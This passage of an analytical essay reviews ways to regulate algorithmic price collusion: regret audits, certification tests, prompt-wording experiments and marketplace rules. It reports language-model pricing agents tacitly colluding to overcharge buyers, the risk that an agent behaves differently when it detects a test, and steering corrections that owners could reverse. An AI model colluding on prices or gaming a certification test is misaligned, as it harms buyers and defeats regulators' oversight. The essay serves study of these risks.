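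The seller's regret still depends on its cost. A price is most profitable when the margin equals 0.25/(1 − share), which here is 0.25/0.6332 = 0.395. So 1.92 would be the seller's best price, and its regret would be zero, if its cost were 1.92 − 0.395 = 1.525.

| Cost assumed | Profit at 1.92 | Best price against a rival at 1.92 | Profit at that price | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.337 | 1.66 | 0.410 | 0.072 |
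| 1.10 | 0.301 | 1.70 | 0.350 | 0.049 |
| 1.25 | 0.246 | 1.77 | 0.267 | 0.021 |
| 1.525 | 0.145 | 1.92 | 0.145 | 0.000 |

Hartline and colleagues let the auditor work with a range of possible costs and use whichever cost makes the regret smallest. If the auditor is sure the cost is at most 1.10, the seller has to explain a regret of at least 0.049. If the range extends to 1.53, the seller passes.

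Regret also detects moderate overcharging poorly. If both sellers charge 1.60, buyers pay about 9 per cent more than the competitive price, but each seller's regret is only 0.005, about 2 per cent of its profit. Undercutting a slightly raised price adds little profit, so a test loose enough to allow for ordinary mistakes would also pass sellers who charge prices like these.

### The records an auditor needs

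An auditor can see what a seller sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues solve this by requiring programs to vary their prices at random. For each period, the seller records its price, its sales and the probability that its program would choose each possible price. (The researchers suggest that cryptography could prove the seller drew its prices from those probabilities.) Suppose a program charges 1.66 in a random 5 per cent of periods and sells 0.62 each time. To estimate sales per period at that price, the auditor enters 0.62/0.05 = 12.4 for those periods and 0 for all the others. The average across all periods is 0.62, which is correct.

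The auditor doesn't need access to source code or rivals' records. The auditor also judges the program by its behaviour in the real market. In a laboratory, a program could detect that it was being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests.

But the estimates are very noisy when a program rarely tries a price. Let k be the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest one, π the smallest probability with which the program charges any price, r the regret the auditor is willing to accept, and α the chance of error. The test is sure to work if the number of periods is at least

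T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

With that much data, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose the seller in the worked example chooses among 15 prices up to 1.97 and charges each at least 1 per cent of the time, and the auditor accepts a 5 per cent chance of error. To be sure of failing the seller with a regret of 0.072, the auditor would set r at 0.036. By the formula, the test would then need about 125 billion periods, or some 4,000 years of setting a new price every second. That much data guarantees the result even in the worst case, and a well-designed test might need far less. Still, even the later paper on the method says it suits online markets with very frequent sales and a lot of data.

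### Prices that a seller never charges

The original test also has the drawback of requiring every program to give every price some chance of being chosen in every period. A shop may have good reasons never to charge certain prices. It might prefer 2.99 to 3.00, for example, or know something about its customers that makes a price pointless. Many sellers also could not say exactly how likely their program was to choose each price, or would not want to share that information.

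*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* therefore drops the requirement. For a price the seller never charged, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. Customers do not buy more when a price goes up, so sales at that price can be no higher than at the nearest lower price the seller did charge. If the seller never charged a lower price, the auditor assumes it would have sold to the whole market. The seller passes if its regret is low even under these assumptions.

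This puts a burden of proof on the seller that can be heavy. Suppose a seller charges the competitive price of 1.473 in every period. The auditor has to assume that it would have sold the same quantity, 0.471, at a price of 1.97, for a gain of (1.97 − 1.473) × 0.471 = 0.234 a period, which is more than the seller's entire profit. Assuming a different cost does not help, because the extra revenue would be the same. So a perfectly competitive seller that never changes its price fails the audit. To pass, it would occasionally have to charge too much and show that customers leave. The Gemini and Claude agents in Lee's experiment, which soon settled on nearly constant prices, would probably fail whether those prices were high or low.

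When a seller cannot supply probabilities, the auditor can count how often the seller charged each price over a period. This works only if the program changes its behaviour slowly, and the researchers do not yet have a way to check this.

A pass applies only to the seller's record, not to the program behind it. The refined paper describes a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and passes if the competitive one runs. A pass also shows only that the seller's prices make sense for some plausible cost and for the information those prices reveal, so they may still be high. But if every seller passes at its true cost, none could have gained much by swapping any of its prices for another, which is what Hartline and colleagues mean by a competitive market.

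### Would it punish the wrong sellers?

Hartline and colleagues would require pricing programs to keep passing the test and would make failure itself unlawful. This could catch a seller whose prices are high only because it uses a crude markup. They reply in the refined paper that good programs are readily available, and that a business that wants to make money has no sensible reason to use one that fails to do so. That seems fair to a large chain choosing between software vendors, but less fair to a corner shop that might fail the test only because it keeps its prices steady.

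A seller can also fail the test by charging too little, because that gives up profit too. Suppose a discounter charges 1.30 while its rival charges 1.473. It gets 64% of the customers and earns 0.192, when it could have earned 0.223, so its regret is 0.031. A seller that keeps its price at 1.78 beside a rival at 1.78 has about the same regret. The discounter would have no defence unless its cost could plausibly be as low as 0.60. A legislature could avoid this by counting only the gains from charging less, but the published guarantees are for the full test.

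The test also doesn't allow for investment in the future. A new shop may sell cheaply for a year to win loyal customers, and the test would count this as regret. The method assumes that a seller's cost stays the same throughout the audit, which would be wrong for petrol.

### Would it discourage good software?

A penalty based on an outdated benchmark would punish whichever program first detected a rise in demand. The regret test avoids this because it lets sellers respond to anything they know. Hotels that all charge more on weekdays, when business travellers arrive, are using information sensibly and would have no regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) lists this freedom to use information as one of four requirements for regulating pricing programs. The others are that any seller can comply whatever its rivals do, that compliance does not take unreasonable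 computing power, and that the regulator can work from observable data without seeing the code.

The random prices have a drawback, however. A program that charges each of 15 prices at least 1 per cent of the time spends 15 per cent of its periods on prices chosen for the auditor. If the rule covers only software, some owners may also return to setting prices by hand and coordinate tacitly, which would remain lawful.

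In 1988 the American judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could make a firm choose prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The regret test offers an answer. A seller may respond to its competitors' actual prices as it likes, but it cannot justify its own price by how it expects them to react. This defines lawful conduct without setting a price, but it also forbids acting on foresight that many businesspeople would consider ordinary good judgement.

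Some laws and proposals try to stop pricing programs from passing each other information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that this approach is worse than judging programs by their results. They prove that in some games, programs that make full use of what they learn cannot avoid generating information that is valuable to one another, even if they never exchange messages. They conclude that a ban on all exchange of such information would prevent programs from learning to compete.

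The proof supports outcome-based rules less strongly than this suggests. It relies on games built for the purpose, and the paper cites research showing that in certain pricing games, common learning programs do settle at the ordinary competitive equilibrium, where no valuable information remains. The proof also gives little reason to reject rules on pooled data. The RealPage settlement, for example, stops landlords' confidential records from shaping their competitors' rents but leaves separate programs free to learn from the market.

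### Delay and false costs

Garra's agents lost money in the same period they overcharged, but a court judgment may take years. A learning program that discounts future profit would hardly connect such a late penalty with the price that caused it. So liability would have to fall on owners, who can understand the law and choose a different program. Continuous audits would shorten the delay only if they could reach a verdict from much less data than the formula above requires.

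The dependence on costs is a more serious weakness. The refined paper shows this with two Q-learners in a market where buyers value each product at random between 0 and 1. The sellers' costs were 0.1 and 0.2, and over a million periods the programs usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The most profitable competitive outcome was 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller had an estimated regret of 0.012 and would fail a test with a limit of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, its regret was about 0.003 and it would pass. Nobody had lied about anything, since the programs had simply found prices that suited a seller with higher costs. (These figures leave out the margin for error that the formal test adds. With so little random pricing, that margin would be larger than the highest price, and every seller would fail.)

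The researchers suggest that a regulator investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and that software vendors keep a log of the costs their customers enter. A log would have exposed these Q-learners, because they used their true costs. But it would not stop owners from entering false ones. In the worked example's market, if both owners entered a cost of 1.525, two perfectly competitive programs would each charge 1.92. Both sellers would pass the audit and earn almost the full monopoly profit. The regulator would then have to check invoices, as in any investigation of prices, though invoices are probably easier to check than the reasons behind a program's prices.

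### Who is liable for a joint result?

High prices in these markets usually depend on at least two agents, and it may be unfair to punish one owner for what its agent did only because of another agent. A benchmark penalty can be unfair in this way, even charging a seller that undercuts more than the one that keeps its price high. Suppose one seller holds its price at 1.925 and the other charges 1.662, the most profitable reply. If this continued under Garra's formula, the undercutter would pay about 7.5 a period and the other seller about 6.3. The undercutter's price is still above the benchmark, and it pays more because it sells nearly three times as much.

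The regret test assigns blame as most people would. The undercutter has no regret, because it could not have earned more against a rival charging 1.925. The other seller earns 0.201 but could have earned 0.305 by charging about 1.55, so its regret is 0.104. An owner can also always comply on its own, because the test requires only that its agent respond well to whatever the others do. This is a strong reply to the objection that owners would be held responsible for a result no single agent caused.

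But a regulator who examines sellers one by one can also miss collusion between them. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can take money from the other side of a market while each agent's own record looks competitive. The regulator would therefore also need to compare sellers' records with each other.

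## Can agents be built or instructed not to collude?

Rules based on results take effect only after buyers have paid, whereas design constraints would apply earlier. Regulators could restrict the algorithm, the data it receives, how often it changes prices, or the instructions its owner gives it. They could also require a test before anyone uses it.

### Banning algorithms that punish price cuts

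In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) argued that programs that come to collude without human help do not break section 1 of the Sherman Act. He proposed making certain pricing algorithms unlawful in themselves, even if their owners had made no agreement. In his account, a seller colludes when its strategy keeps a rival's price high by rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. An authority could look for such strategies by reading a program's code or by running the program and watching the prices it sets.

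This approach relies on software being easier to inspect than people. While a manager's plan to punish a price cut may exist only in her head, a program's plan is stored somewhere, and an examiner may be able to find it before anyone cuts a price. A ban on strategies would also leave high prices lawful, so sellers with high costs or popular products could still charge them, and the regulator would not need to work out a competitive price for every market.

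Q-learners are probably the easiest programs to examine, because an examiner can read from a program's table what it would charge after any pair of prices. Suppose it charges 1.78 if both sellers last charged 1.78, and 1.54 if its rival last charged 1.66. The second response alone proves little, because a seller interested only in immediate profit would charge about 1.55 against a rival at 1.66. But against a rival at 1.78, that seller would charge 1.61, well below the program's 1.78. The program gives up immediate profit while its rival's price is high and stops doing so after the rival cuts its price. An examiner can see this only by comparing rows of the table.

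A language model has no such table. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read a pricing strategy from them. An authority would have to run the model and observe its behaviour, perhaps by forcing price cuts as Tran and Yu did.

The banned strategies would also be hard to define. A shop that promises to match any competitor's lower price responds to price cuts as strongly as some of the programs that punish them. A more serious problem is that prices can be high without any threat. For example, a seller can use carefully chosen random prices to exploit a rival's learning program. Neither seller punishes anyone, so both might pass the test. The agents that Tran and Yu trained against tit-for-tat would also pass, because they ignored price cuts, even though they charged more than the monopoly price. Harrington's approach fits the strict meaning of collusion well, but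 it would not protect buyers in these cases.

### Requiring a method that learns from missed profit

A regulator could require sellers to use an approved kind of algorithm instead of auditing their records for swap regret, which is the gain a seller missed by not swapping some prices for others. The natural candidates are algorithms mathematically proven to make this regret disappear in the long run.

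One building block is a method called exponential weights, which Hartline describes in his review. It chooses each price with a probability proportional to

(1 + ε)^(total profit that price would have earned so far / h)

where h is the most a seller can earn in one period and ε sets how fast the program learns. Suppose a program in the worked example's market can charge 1.925 or 1.662, and its rival stays at 1.925. In each period the lower price would earn 0.412 and the higher one 0.337. After 100 periods the totals differ by 7.4. With h = 0.43 and ε = 0.1, the program is then 1.1^(7.4/0.43), or about five times, as likely to choose the lower price. It learns this even if it has rarely charged that price, because it credits every price with what it would have earned.

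With k possible prices, n periods and a suitable ε, the program's average regret per period is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For 15 prices and h = 0.43, this bound falls below 0.01 after about 20,000 periods, or two weeks at one price a minute. The guarantee is weaker than no swap regret because it compares the program only with the best single price, but a construction by Blum and Mansour turns any method that has it into one with no swap regret.

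The stronger guarantee, no swap regret, limits how much a rival can gain by manipulating a program. If a program has only the weaker guarantee, a rival can sometimes earn more than it could by committing to a pricing policy and letting the program find its best reply. If the program has no swap regret, the rival cannot earn more than that in the long run. But the rival can still commit to a policy that raises prices, as the slow seller and the seller with random prices did in earlier examples. The market with random prices became competitive when both sellers used the stricter method, so a rule that exempted one of them could fail.

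The standard proof also assumes that the program learns what every price would have earned. A shop sees only what it sold at the price it charged, and methods that work with this information learn more slowly. The proof further assumes that today's price does not affect tomorrow's profit. This is false for an airline with 20 seats left, because a seat sold today cannot be sold tomorrow. General language models come with no such guarantee, so a rule that strictly required one would in effect ban them from setting prices.

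### Limiting what programs see and how often they act

MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that algorithms can raise prices in competitive markets without collusion, and that one firm with a superior algorithm can be enough to start this. They propose regulating "when and how firms set prices", drawing on how governments responded to new pricing methods in the early twentieth century.

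A rule might stop a pricing program from using rivals' current prices, or limit how often it changes its own. Either restriction would help where a slow seller raises its price because it knows a fast rival will follow. If both had to set their prices for the week at the same time, neither could raise its price first and count on the other to follow. Prices would then return to the competitive level if the sellers cared only about that week's profit.

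But learning programs may find it easier to keep prices high if they all change them at the same time. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, point out that earlier simulations had programs act either at the same moment or strictly in turn. They let two Q-learners change prices at random times. Whenever one acted, the other acted at the same moment with probability q, which they varied from 0 (never together) to 1 (always together). The result depended strongly on what the programs could see.

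| What each program knew about its rival | When high prices emerged |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only if the programs often acted together |
| Its average price since the program last acted | Only if they acted together most of the time |
| Its current price | Even if they rarely acted together |

The first result fits the earlier explanation of learning errors, since a program that changes its price while the other's stays fixed learns how much undercutting actually earns.

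A program that tracks only a rival's average price can miss a price cut. Suppose the rival charges 1.78 for nine-tenths of the time since the program last acted, then cuts to 1.66. The average is 1.77. If the program rounds this to the nearest of the 15 prices in the original experiment, it gets 1.78 and doesn't punish the cut. A program that observes the current price can respond the next time it acts, which may be why high prices survived when programs had that information.

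Petrol pricing offers a rough comparison. Since 2001, Western Australia has made petrol stations change their prices simultaneously, once a day, to help drivers compare them. Australia's competition regulator and academics have argued for years about the effect, but according to Conjeaud and colleagues most academic evidence points to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also published station prices but let stations choose when to change them, and a 2026 study by Montag and colleagues found that this helped competition. The Australian scheme began long before learning software was common, so it is better evidence about people than about programs. Still, it shows that limiting how often sellers change prices can backfire if they must all do so at the same time.

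Conjeaud and colleagues suggest adding random delays to price changes. This might disrupt learned coordination, but it may do little about the advantage of a faster seller. Their simulations did not test that advantage, because the two programs acted equally often on average. Some firms already think about timing; the researchers quote a pricing vendor that tells its customers to make their most aggressive moves while competitors are outside business hours.

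Hiding current prices looks more promising in these simulations, but only if programs also act at different times. It would be hard to enforce online, where prices are public, and it could backfire, judging by Wu and Zeevi's model. A rule that let programs see only delayed or averaged prices from rivals would be less drastic than a ban, but nobody seems to have tested one on language-model agents.

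Slower pricing can also hurt buyers directly. In a hypothetical town with 100 hotel rooms, hotels learn only on the day whether a night will be busy. At price p, 120 − p people want a room on a quiet night and 220 − p do on a busy one. Demand matches the 100 rooms at a price of 20 on a quiet night and 120 on a busy one. If the hotels must always charge 70, 50 rooms stay empty on the quiet night and 50 people find no room on the busy one.

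A guest's benefit is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. Over one busy night and one quiet night, the total benefit falls from 10,000 to 8,750, assuming the hotels assign rooms at random when too many people want them. Guests on the busy night gain from the lower price, but guests on the quiet night lose more. A limit on price changes would cost buyers less where demand is steady.

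### How wording changes the price

Owners steer language-model agents with written instructions, so a regulator might hope to control the wording. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; updated August 2026) tests what difference the wording makes.

The researchers used the two-seller market from the worked example and ran each seller on GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the monopoly price when it had no competitor. Each agent saw its cost, a price it should not exceed, up to 100 periods of results and the notes it had written the period before. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was a program. Agents could communicate only through their prices, and each run lasted 300 periods.

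The instructions came in two versions, both of which Garra later borrowed. The first warned the agent against undermining profitability. The second reminded it that it would sell more at lower prices and encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices. Both told the agent to explore different strategies, and neither suggested cooperating with the rival.

In 21 runs of each, both versions produced prices above the competitive level, but the first produced much higher ones. Some prices under the first version were above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Under the second version, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, still 15 per cent above the competitive price. The second version's reminder that lower prices sell more did not teach the agents anything new, because agents with the first version said the same when asked, but it may have changed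 what they paid attention to. The two versions also gave different advice about risk, so the experiment cannot show which phrase mattered most.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' notes influenced their prices. They returned to an early period of a finished run and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both changes are small, about 4 per cent of the monopoly margin.

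The researchers also told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. The average price hardly moved, although in theory an agent that cares less about the future should have more reason to undercut. The agents mentioned price wars more often than before. A stronger instruction might have worked, since Keppo and colleagues got competitive prices when they told agents to care only about the present.

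GPT-4 is an older model, without the long reasoning stage that newer models go through before answering or the built-in memory that many agents now have. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.2 with its reasoning set to high, using only the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The profit index, based on average profit, was 0.43, well below GPT-4's with the same wording. GPT-5.2 still overcharged, but the rerun does not show whether it is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4.

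Fish and colleagues ask how firms should monitor their pricing agents, but do not propose a rule. They warn that sellers acting in good faith may be misled, for example by ChatGPT's assurance that it would not help a user collude. American officials may not accept ignorance as an excuse. In a 2026 speech that the paper quotes, Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But an American prosecutor would still need to prove an agreement.

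Others want owners to disclose the instructions they give their agents. Jain and Kiran (2025) call for this in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, and for firms to test several wordings before using an agent. In their experiment, two Gemini agents chose how much to produce of two products. When told to be efficient, the agents divided the products between them within two rounds, but when told to dominate their competitor, they had only partly divided them after five. The experiment ran for only ten rounds with each wording, so it is weak evidence about the effect of particular words.

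Disclosing agents' instructions to a regulator could still help investigators find those that plainly ask for collusion. Publishing the instructions would be riskier, because rivals might use them to signal to each other how they intend to price. A law firm quoted by Fish and colleagues advises clients to keep details of their pricing algorithms private for this reason.

### Telling an agent not to collude

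The simplest instruction is to forbid collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that this did not work on a small reasoning model. Its researchers, from the Montreal institute Mila, IBM and Tara Research, mostly used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with about 7 billion parameters. They put two copies in the same market and tested each instruction in 20 runs of 300 periods, then tried some of them on OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4.

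| Instruction | DeepSeek price | DeepSeek profit index | GPT-5.4 price | GPT-5.4 profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a description of how cartels work | 2.07 | 0.01 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a warning about penalties | 1.96 | 0.21 | 1.47 | 0.00 |

Forbidding collusion raised the small model's prices but lowered its profits. Two sellers who both held their price at 1.90 would have earned almost the full monopoly profit, so these agents' prices must have differed or fluctuated a great deal, which looks more like confusion than collusion. Buyers still paid 14 per cent more than when the agents were told only to maximise profit.

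GPT-5.4, the more capable model, priced at the competitive level with each of the three warnings, which weakens the paper's general claim that reasoning agents collude even when told not to. But the test was easy. The agents' history began with prices within 0.05 of the competitive price, so an agent that stayed near its starting point would have got the same result. A harder test would start both agents at 1.90 to see whether they lowered their prices.

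It is also unclear how instructions to seek profit and not to collude would interact outside the laboratory. An owner who forbids collusion but keeps rewriting the instructions until profits rise may unintentionally end up with wording that defeats the ban.

### Certification before use

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* concludes that a reasoning agent should have to pass a behavioural test before making decisions in a market. The burden would be on the owner to show that the agent competes, rather than on the authority to prove that it colludes.

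The paper leaves the details of the test open but sets out some principles. The certifier should keep the test scenarios secret and change them often, so that developers cannot train their agents to pass. It should test each agent against copies of itself and against programs known to collude or compete. To pass, the agent would have to price close to the competitive level. Low profit would not be enough, because the confused DeepSeek agents had low profits and very high prices. A certificate would cover a fixed set of instructions, and retraining the model or adding to its instructions would void it. The agent's written reasoning cannot replace such a test, because it did not reliably indicate how competitively these agents priced.

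In a simulated market, the certifier knows the costs and the demand formula, so it can calculate the competitive price exactly. This avoids the hardest problem with penalties based on a benchmark. But the certifier has to assume that the agent will behave in a real market as it did in the test.

The researchers also showed that an agent that fails might be corrected. They found moments in earlier runs that led to unusually high or low profits, and calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups. Shifting the small model's activity in the competitive, low-profit direction while it wrote its answer lowered the price to 1.49 and the profit index to 0.01. The same method worked on several models from another family, though less cleanly on some, one of which reached a profit index of about 0 but still charged 1.57.

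But the correction is easy to reverse. Shifting the activity the other way raised the price to 1.77 and the profit index to 0.78, both higher than when the model was told outright to collude. An owner with access to the model's internals could remove the correction after certification, or reverse it to raise prices. The paper acknowledges that a certified correction would have to be hard to remove, but nobody has yet shown how to make one that is.

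A human manager may lawfully follow a rival's price without a certificate. The paper justifies requiring one for software by arguing that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it difficult. That is part of the reason, but Turner argued that a court could not tell a seller what to do instead. A certificate partly addresses this problem, because an owner would know in advance which agent it may use. But the paper would also treat the use of an uncertified reasoning agent as a sign of intent to collude. GPT-5.4's results make it hard to justify applying that presumption to every such model.

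### Other agents, new models and lost profit

An agent that passes a test may behave differently with other partners. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners at first lost most of their extra profit when paired with new partners, so a short test with unfamiliar partners would have observed them at their most competitive. A competitive agent may also have little influence on the others. In the DeepSeek study, the strength of the correction no longer had a statistically clear effect on the average price when only one of the three sellers received it.

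Testing every combination of products would be a large job. With ten certified products, a market with four sellers could have 715 different combinations. Running each one 20 times for 300 periods would take about 17 million pricing decisions, and an eleventh product would add another 286 combinations. A certifier could test a sample, but it might miss the harmful combinations if they are rare.

General models also change every few months. Fish and colleagues switched from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 between versions of one paper, and the certification researchers were using GPT-5.4 by the summer of 2026. Each new version would need a new test, and an owner may have to upgrade if the developer withdraws the old one.

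An agent's behavior may change after testing even if its model does not. Many agents keep notes, which become part of their instructions in the next period. The certificate would cover the owner's wording but not the notes, and the experiment with replaced notes showed that a sentence in them can change the price. After a year of trading, an agent may therefore behave quite differently from how it did when it passed. Longer tests would help, as would clearing the notes regularly, though clearing them would also erase what the agent had learned about its customers.

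Firms may also lose money by complying. In the worked example, two sellers who both charge 1.78 earn 0.323 each. If one installs a certified agent that charges 1.473 while its rival stays at 1.78, that seller's profit rises slightly to 0.334 and the rival's falls by half to 0.162. But once the rival responds by also charging 1.473, each earns 0.223, about 31 per cent less than at the start.

A firm that complies alone does well against a rival that is slow to react. Fish and colleagues found something similar when they gave two sellers' agents different instructions: the agent with the more competitive wording charged less and earned more. But an owner who expects rivals to respond quickly has little reason to comply voluntarily. Compulsory certification would stop a firm from losing out to uncertified rivals, but the sellers would still earn more if they all weakened their agents' restrictions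 afterwards, so someone would have to keep checking that the agents setting prices are the ones that passed.

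## What can the rules of a marketplace do?

The host of a marketplace could do this checking, because every offer and sale passes through its systems. Unlike a court or a model's developer, it sees all the agents while they trade. It decides which offers buyers see first, and it can fine or remove a seller almost at once. It does not have to prove that sellers agreed to collude, because they accept its rules when they join.

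### Showing buyers the cheapest offer

A host can change how much a seller gains by cutting its price. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two rules for choosing which sellers buyers see. It uses the market from the worked example, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925.

Their first rule, price-directed prominence, shows buyers only the cheapest offers, which means one offer when there are two sellers. Sellers who care only about the current period then undercut each other until the price reaches their cost of 1. Buyers lose some choice, but by the demand formula their average benefit rises from 0.72 to 1.00, in the same units as the price.

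The rule fails if the sellers are patient enough to share the market. Suppose both charge 1.80, the most profitable price when buyers see a single product. The host breaks the tie at random, so each seller gets all the trade half the time and earns 0.276 a period on average. A seller that charged slightly less would earn 0.552 once, but nothing afterwards if its rival responded by permanently cutting its price to cost. Sharing is worth 0.276/(1 − δ), which is at least 0.552 if δ is at least 0.5. The threshold without the rule was 0.39, so the rule makes collusion only a little harder. It also leaves buyers worse off if collusion survives. The price falls from 1.925 to 1.80, but the loss of choice outweighs this, so buyers' average benefit drops from 0.33 to 0.29.

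The second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, also rewards a seller for past price cuts. The seller that buyers see in one period keeps its place in the next, unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 0.30 and nobody can charge less than 1. A seller undercuts the shared price of 1.80 and earns about 0.55. In the next period it cuts its price to 1.30. Its rival can no longer undercut it by more than 0.30, so it keeps its place for as long as it likes and earns 0.283 a period, more than the 0.276 it would earn by sharing. Undercutting therefore pays however patient the sellers are. Both sellers have the same incentive, and no way of sharing the profit can give each of them more than half, so in theory the price falls to cost.

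Johnson and colleagues then tested both rules on Q-learners with a δ of 0.95. Without either rule, the programs charged 1.68 on average. The host could apply a rule to some buyers and show the rest both products. The table compares the results with those under no rule, both for the worked example's products and for much closer substitutes.

| | Worked example (μ = 0.25) | Close substitutes (μ = 0.05) |
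|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: change in price | −7% | −8% |
| Simple rule: change in buyers' benefit | −7% | +35% |
| Dynamic rule: change in price | −18% | −15% |
| Dynamic rule: change in buyers' benefit | +25% | +75% |

The figures for the simple rule come from applying it to all buyers. Those for the dynamic rule come from applying it to the share of buyers that worked best, 96 per cent in the first market and 99 per cent in the second. When the host applied the dynamic rule to everyone, prices jumped back up. Johnson and colleagues think this happened because a seller that no buyer sees earns nothing whatever it charges, so its program cannot learn that a lower price would help. Too large a margin caused a similar problem.

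The results also depended on how the programs learned. Johnson and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates in the first market, applying each rule to 70 per cent of buyers. The simple rule helped buyers in 13 per cent of combinations and the dynamic rule in 68 per cent. With three sellers, the simple rule helped in 0 per cent and the dynamic rule in 98 per cent. Programs that kept track of which seller held the favoured place competed harder, and the largest gain for buyers rose from 25 to 50 per cent. A host that adopts such a rule should therefore explain it to sellers.

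Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) conclude that a marketplace host may need to use sellers' past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Such rules stop the pricing programs from taking turns at winning customers and splitting the profit. The host needs to know only the sellers' prices and doesn't have to estimate a competitive price. But ranking by price alone would reward low-quality goods. The tests also used Q-learners, so it is unclear how language-model agents would respond.

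### Fines that the agents can see coming

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested enforced rules on language-model agents. They reused a market from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues. In each round, two firms choose how much to make of two products, A and B. If the firms make Q units of a product between them, each unit sells for 100 − Q/2. One firm's unit costs are 40 for A and 50 for B, and the other firm's are the reverse.

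In the one-period equilibrium, each firm makes 46.7 units of the product that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other, both products sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444. The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each made only its lower-cost product and held output to 60, the price would be 70 and each would earn 1,800. In the earlier study, agents with unequal costs divided the market in all ten reported runs.

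Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions also banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, a "governance graph" set out penalties that two programs enforced.

The graph is a public file that lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them and the consequences of each. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined or suspended. It returns to active if its behaviour improves.

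A detector with fixed thresholds checks the market's public figures each round. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at once, output that stops varying between firms, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. A second program, the controller, applies only the penalties listed in the file and adds each step to a permanent log. Fines start at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rise to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of 200. A suspended firm produces nothing for several rounds. After two good rounds, a firm earns a credit it can use to reduce its fines. The programs show each agent a notice with its own and its rival's status and advice on how to recover, but they never change its decision.

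The design requires that the chance of a penalty times its size be at least the extra profit from colluding. In this market, dividing the products as described earns each firm an extra 356 a round, and the lowest fine is 630, so a chance of about 56 per cent each round of paying that fine would cancel the gain.

Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of models. Three pairings used the same model twice (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three mixed them. The researchers gave each run a "collusion tier" from 0 to 4, based on how far firms specialised and dominated single products compared with the one-period equilibrium.

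| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Firms' total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforced rules lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the tier for two Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. Mixing models did not help either. Without governance, mixed pairs averaged 3.2 and matched pairs 3.0. In the certification study, however, GPT-5.4 charged the competitive price when told not to collude, so whether a written ban works may depend on the model and the test.

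The controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so being able to read the enforced rules was not the only reason the agents obeyed them.

### Did buyers gain?

The tiers measure how firms divide a market, and a divided market does not always have high prices. Agents in the study by Lin and colleagues often settled on producing about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Combined output of each product was then 85, and the price was 57.5, below the equilibrium price of 63.3. This would still count as severe collusion under the published thresholds. The fall from 50 to 5.6 per cent therefore shows that enforcement stopped firms from specialising, but not that buyers paid less.

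The profit figures are inconclusive. Without governance, the two firms together earned what they would have earned in about 28 rounds at equilibrium, so their profits were above the equilibrium level only if a run was shorter than that. (Lin and colleagues' runs lasted 50 rounds.) Fines account for part of the drop in profits under the enforced rules.

The detector also tracked the concentration and specialisation that the tiers score, and the notices advised firms to "diversify across commodities". An agent that followed this advice would get a better score whether or not it competed harder. The written ban mentioned specialisation too, but it gave no feedback and its wording never changed. A fourth group of agents that received the notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

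Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the fines and credits in pilot runs, keeping a version that reduced severe market division. They then fixed the design and collected new data, which is good practice, but in the same market. They also set the detector's thresholds using the equilibrium and monopoly outcomes, which a real host would not know.

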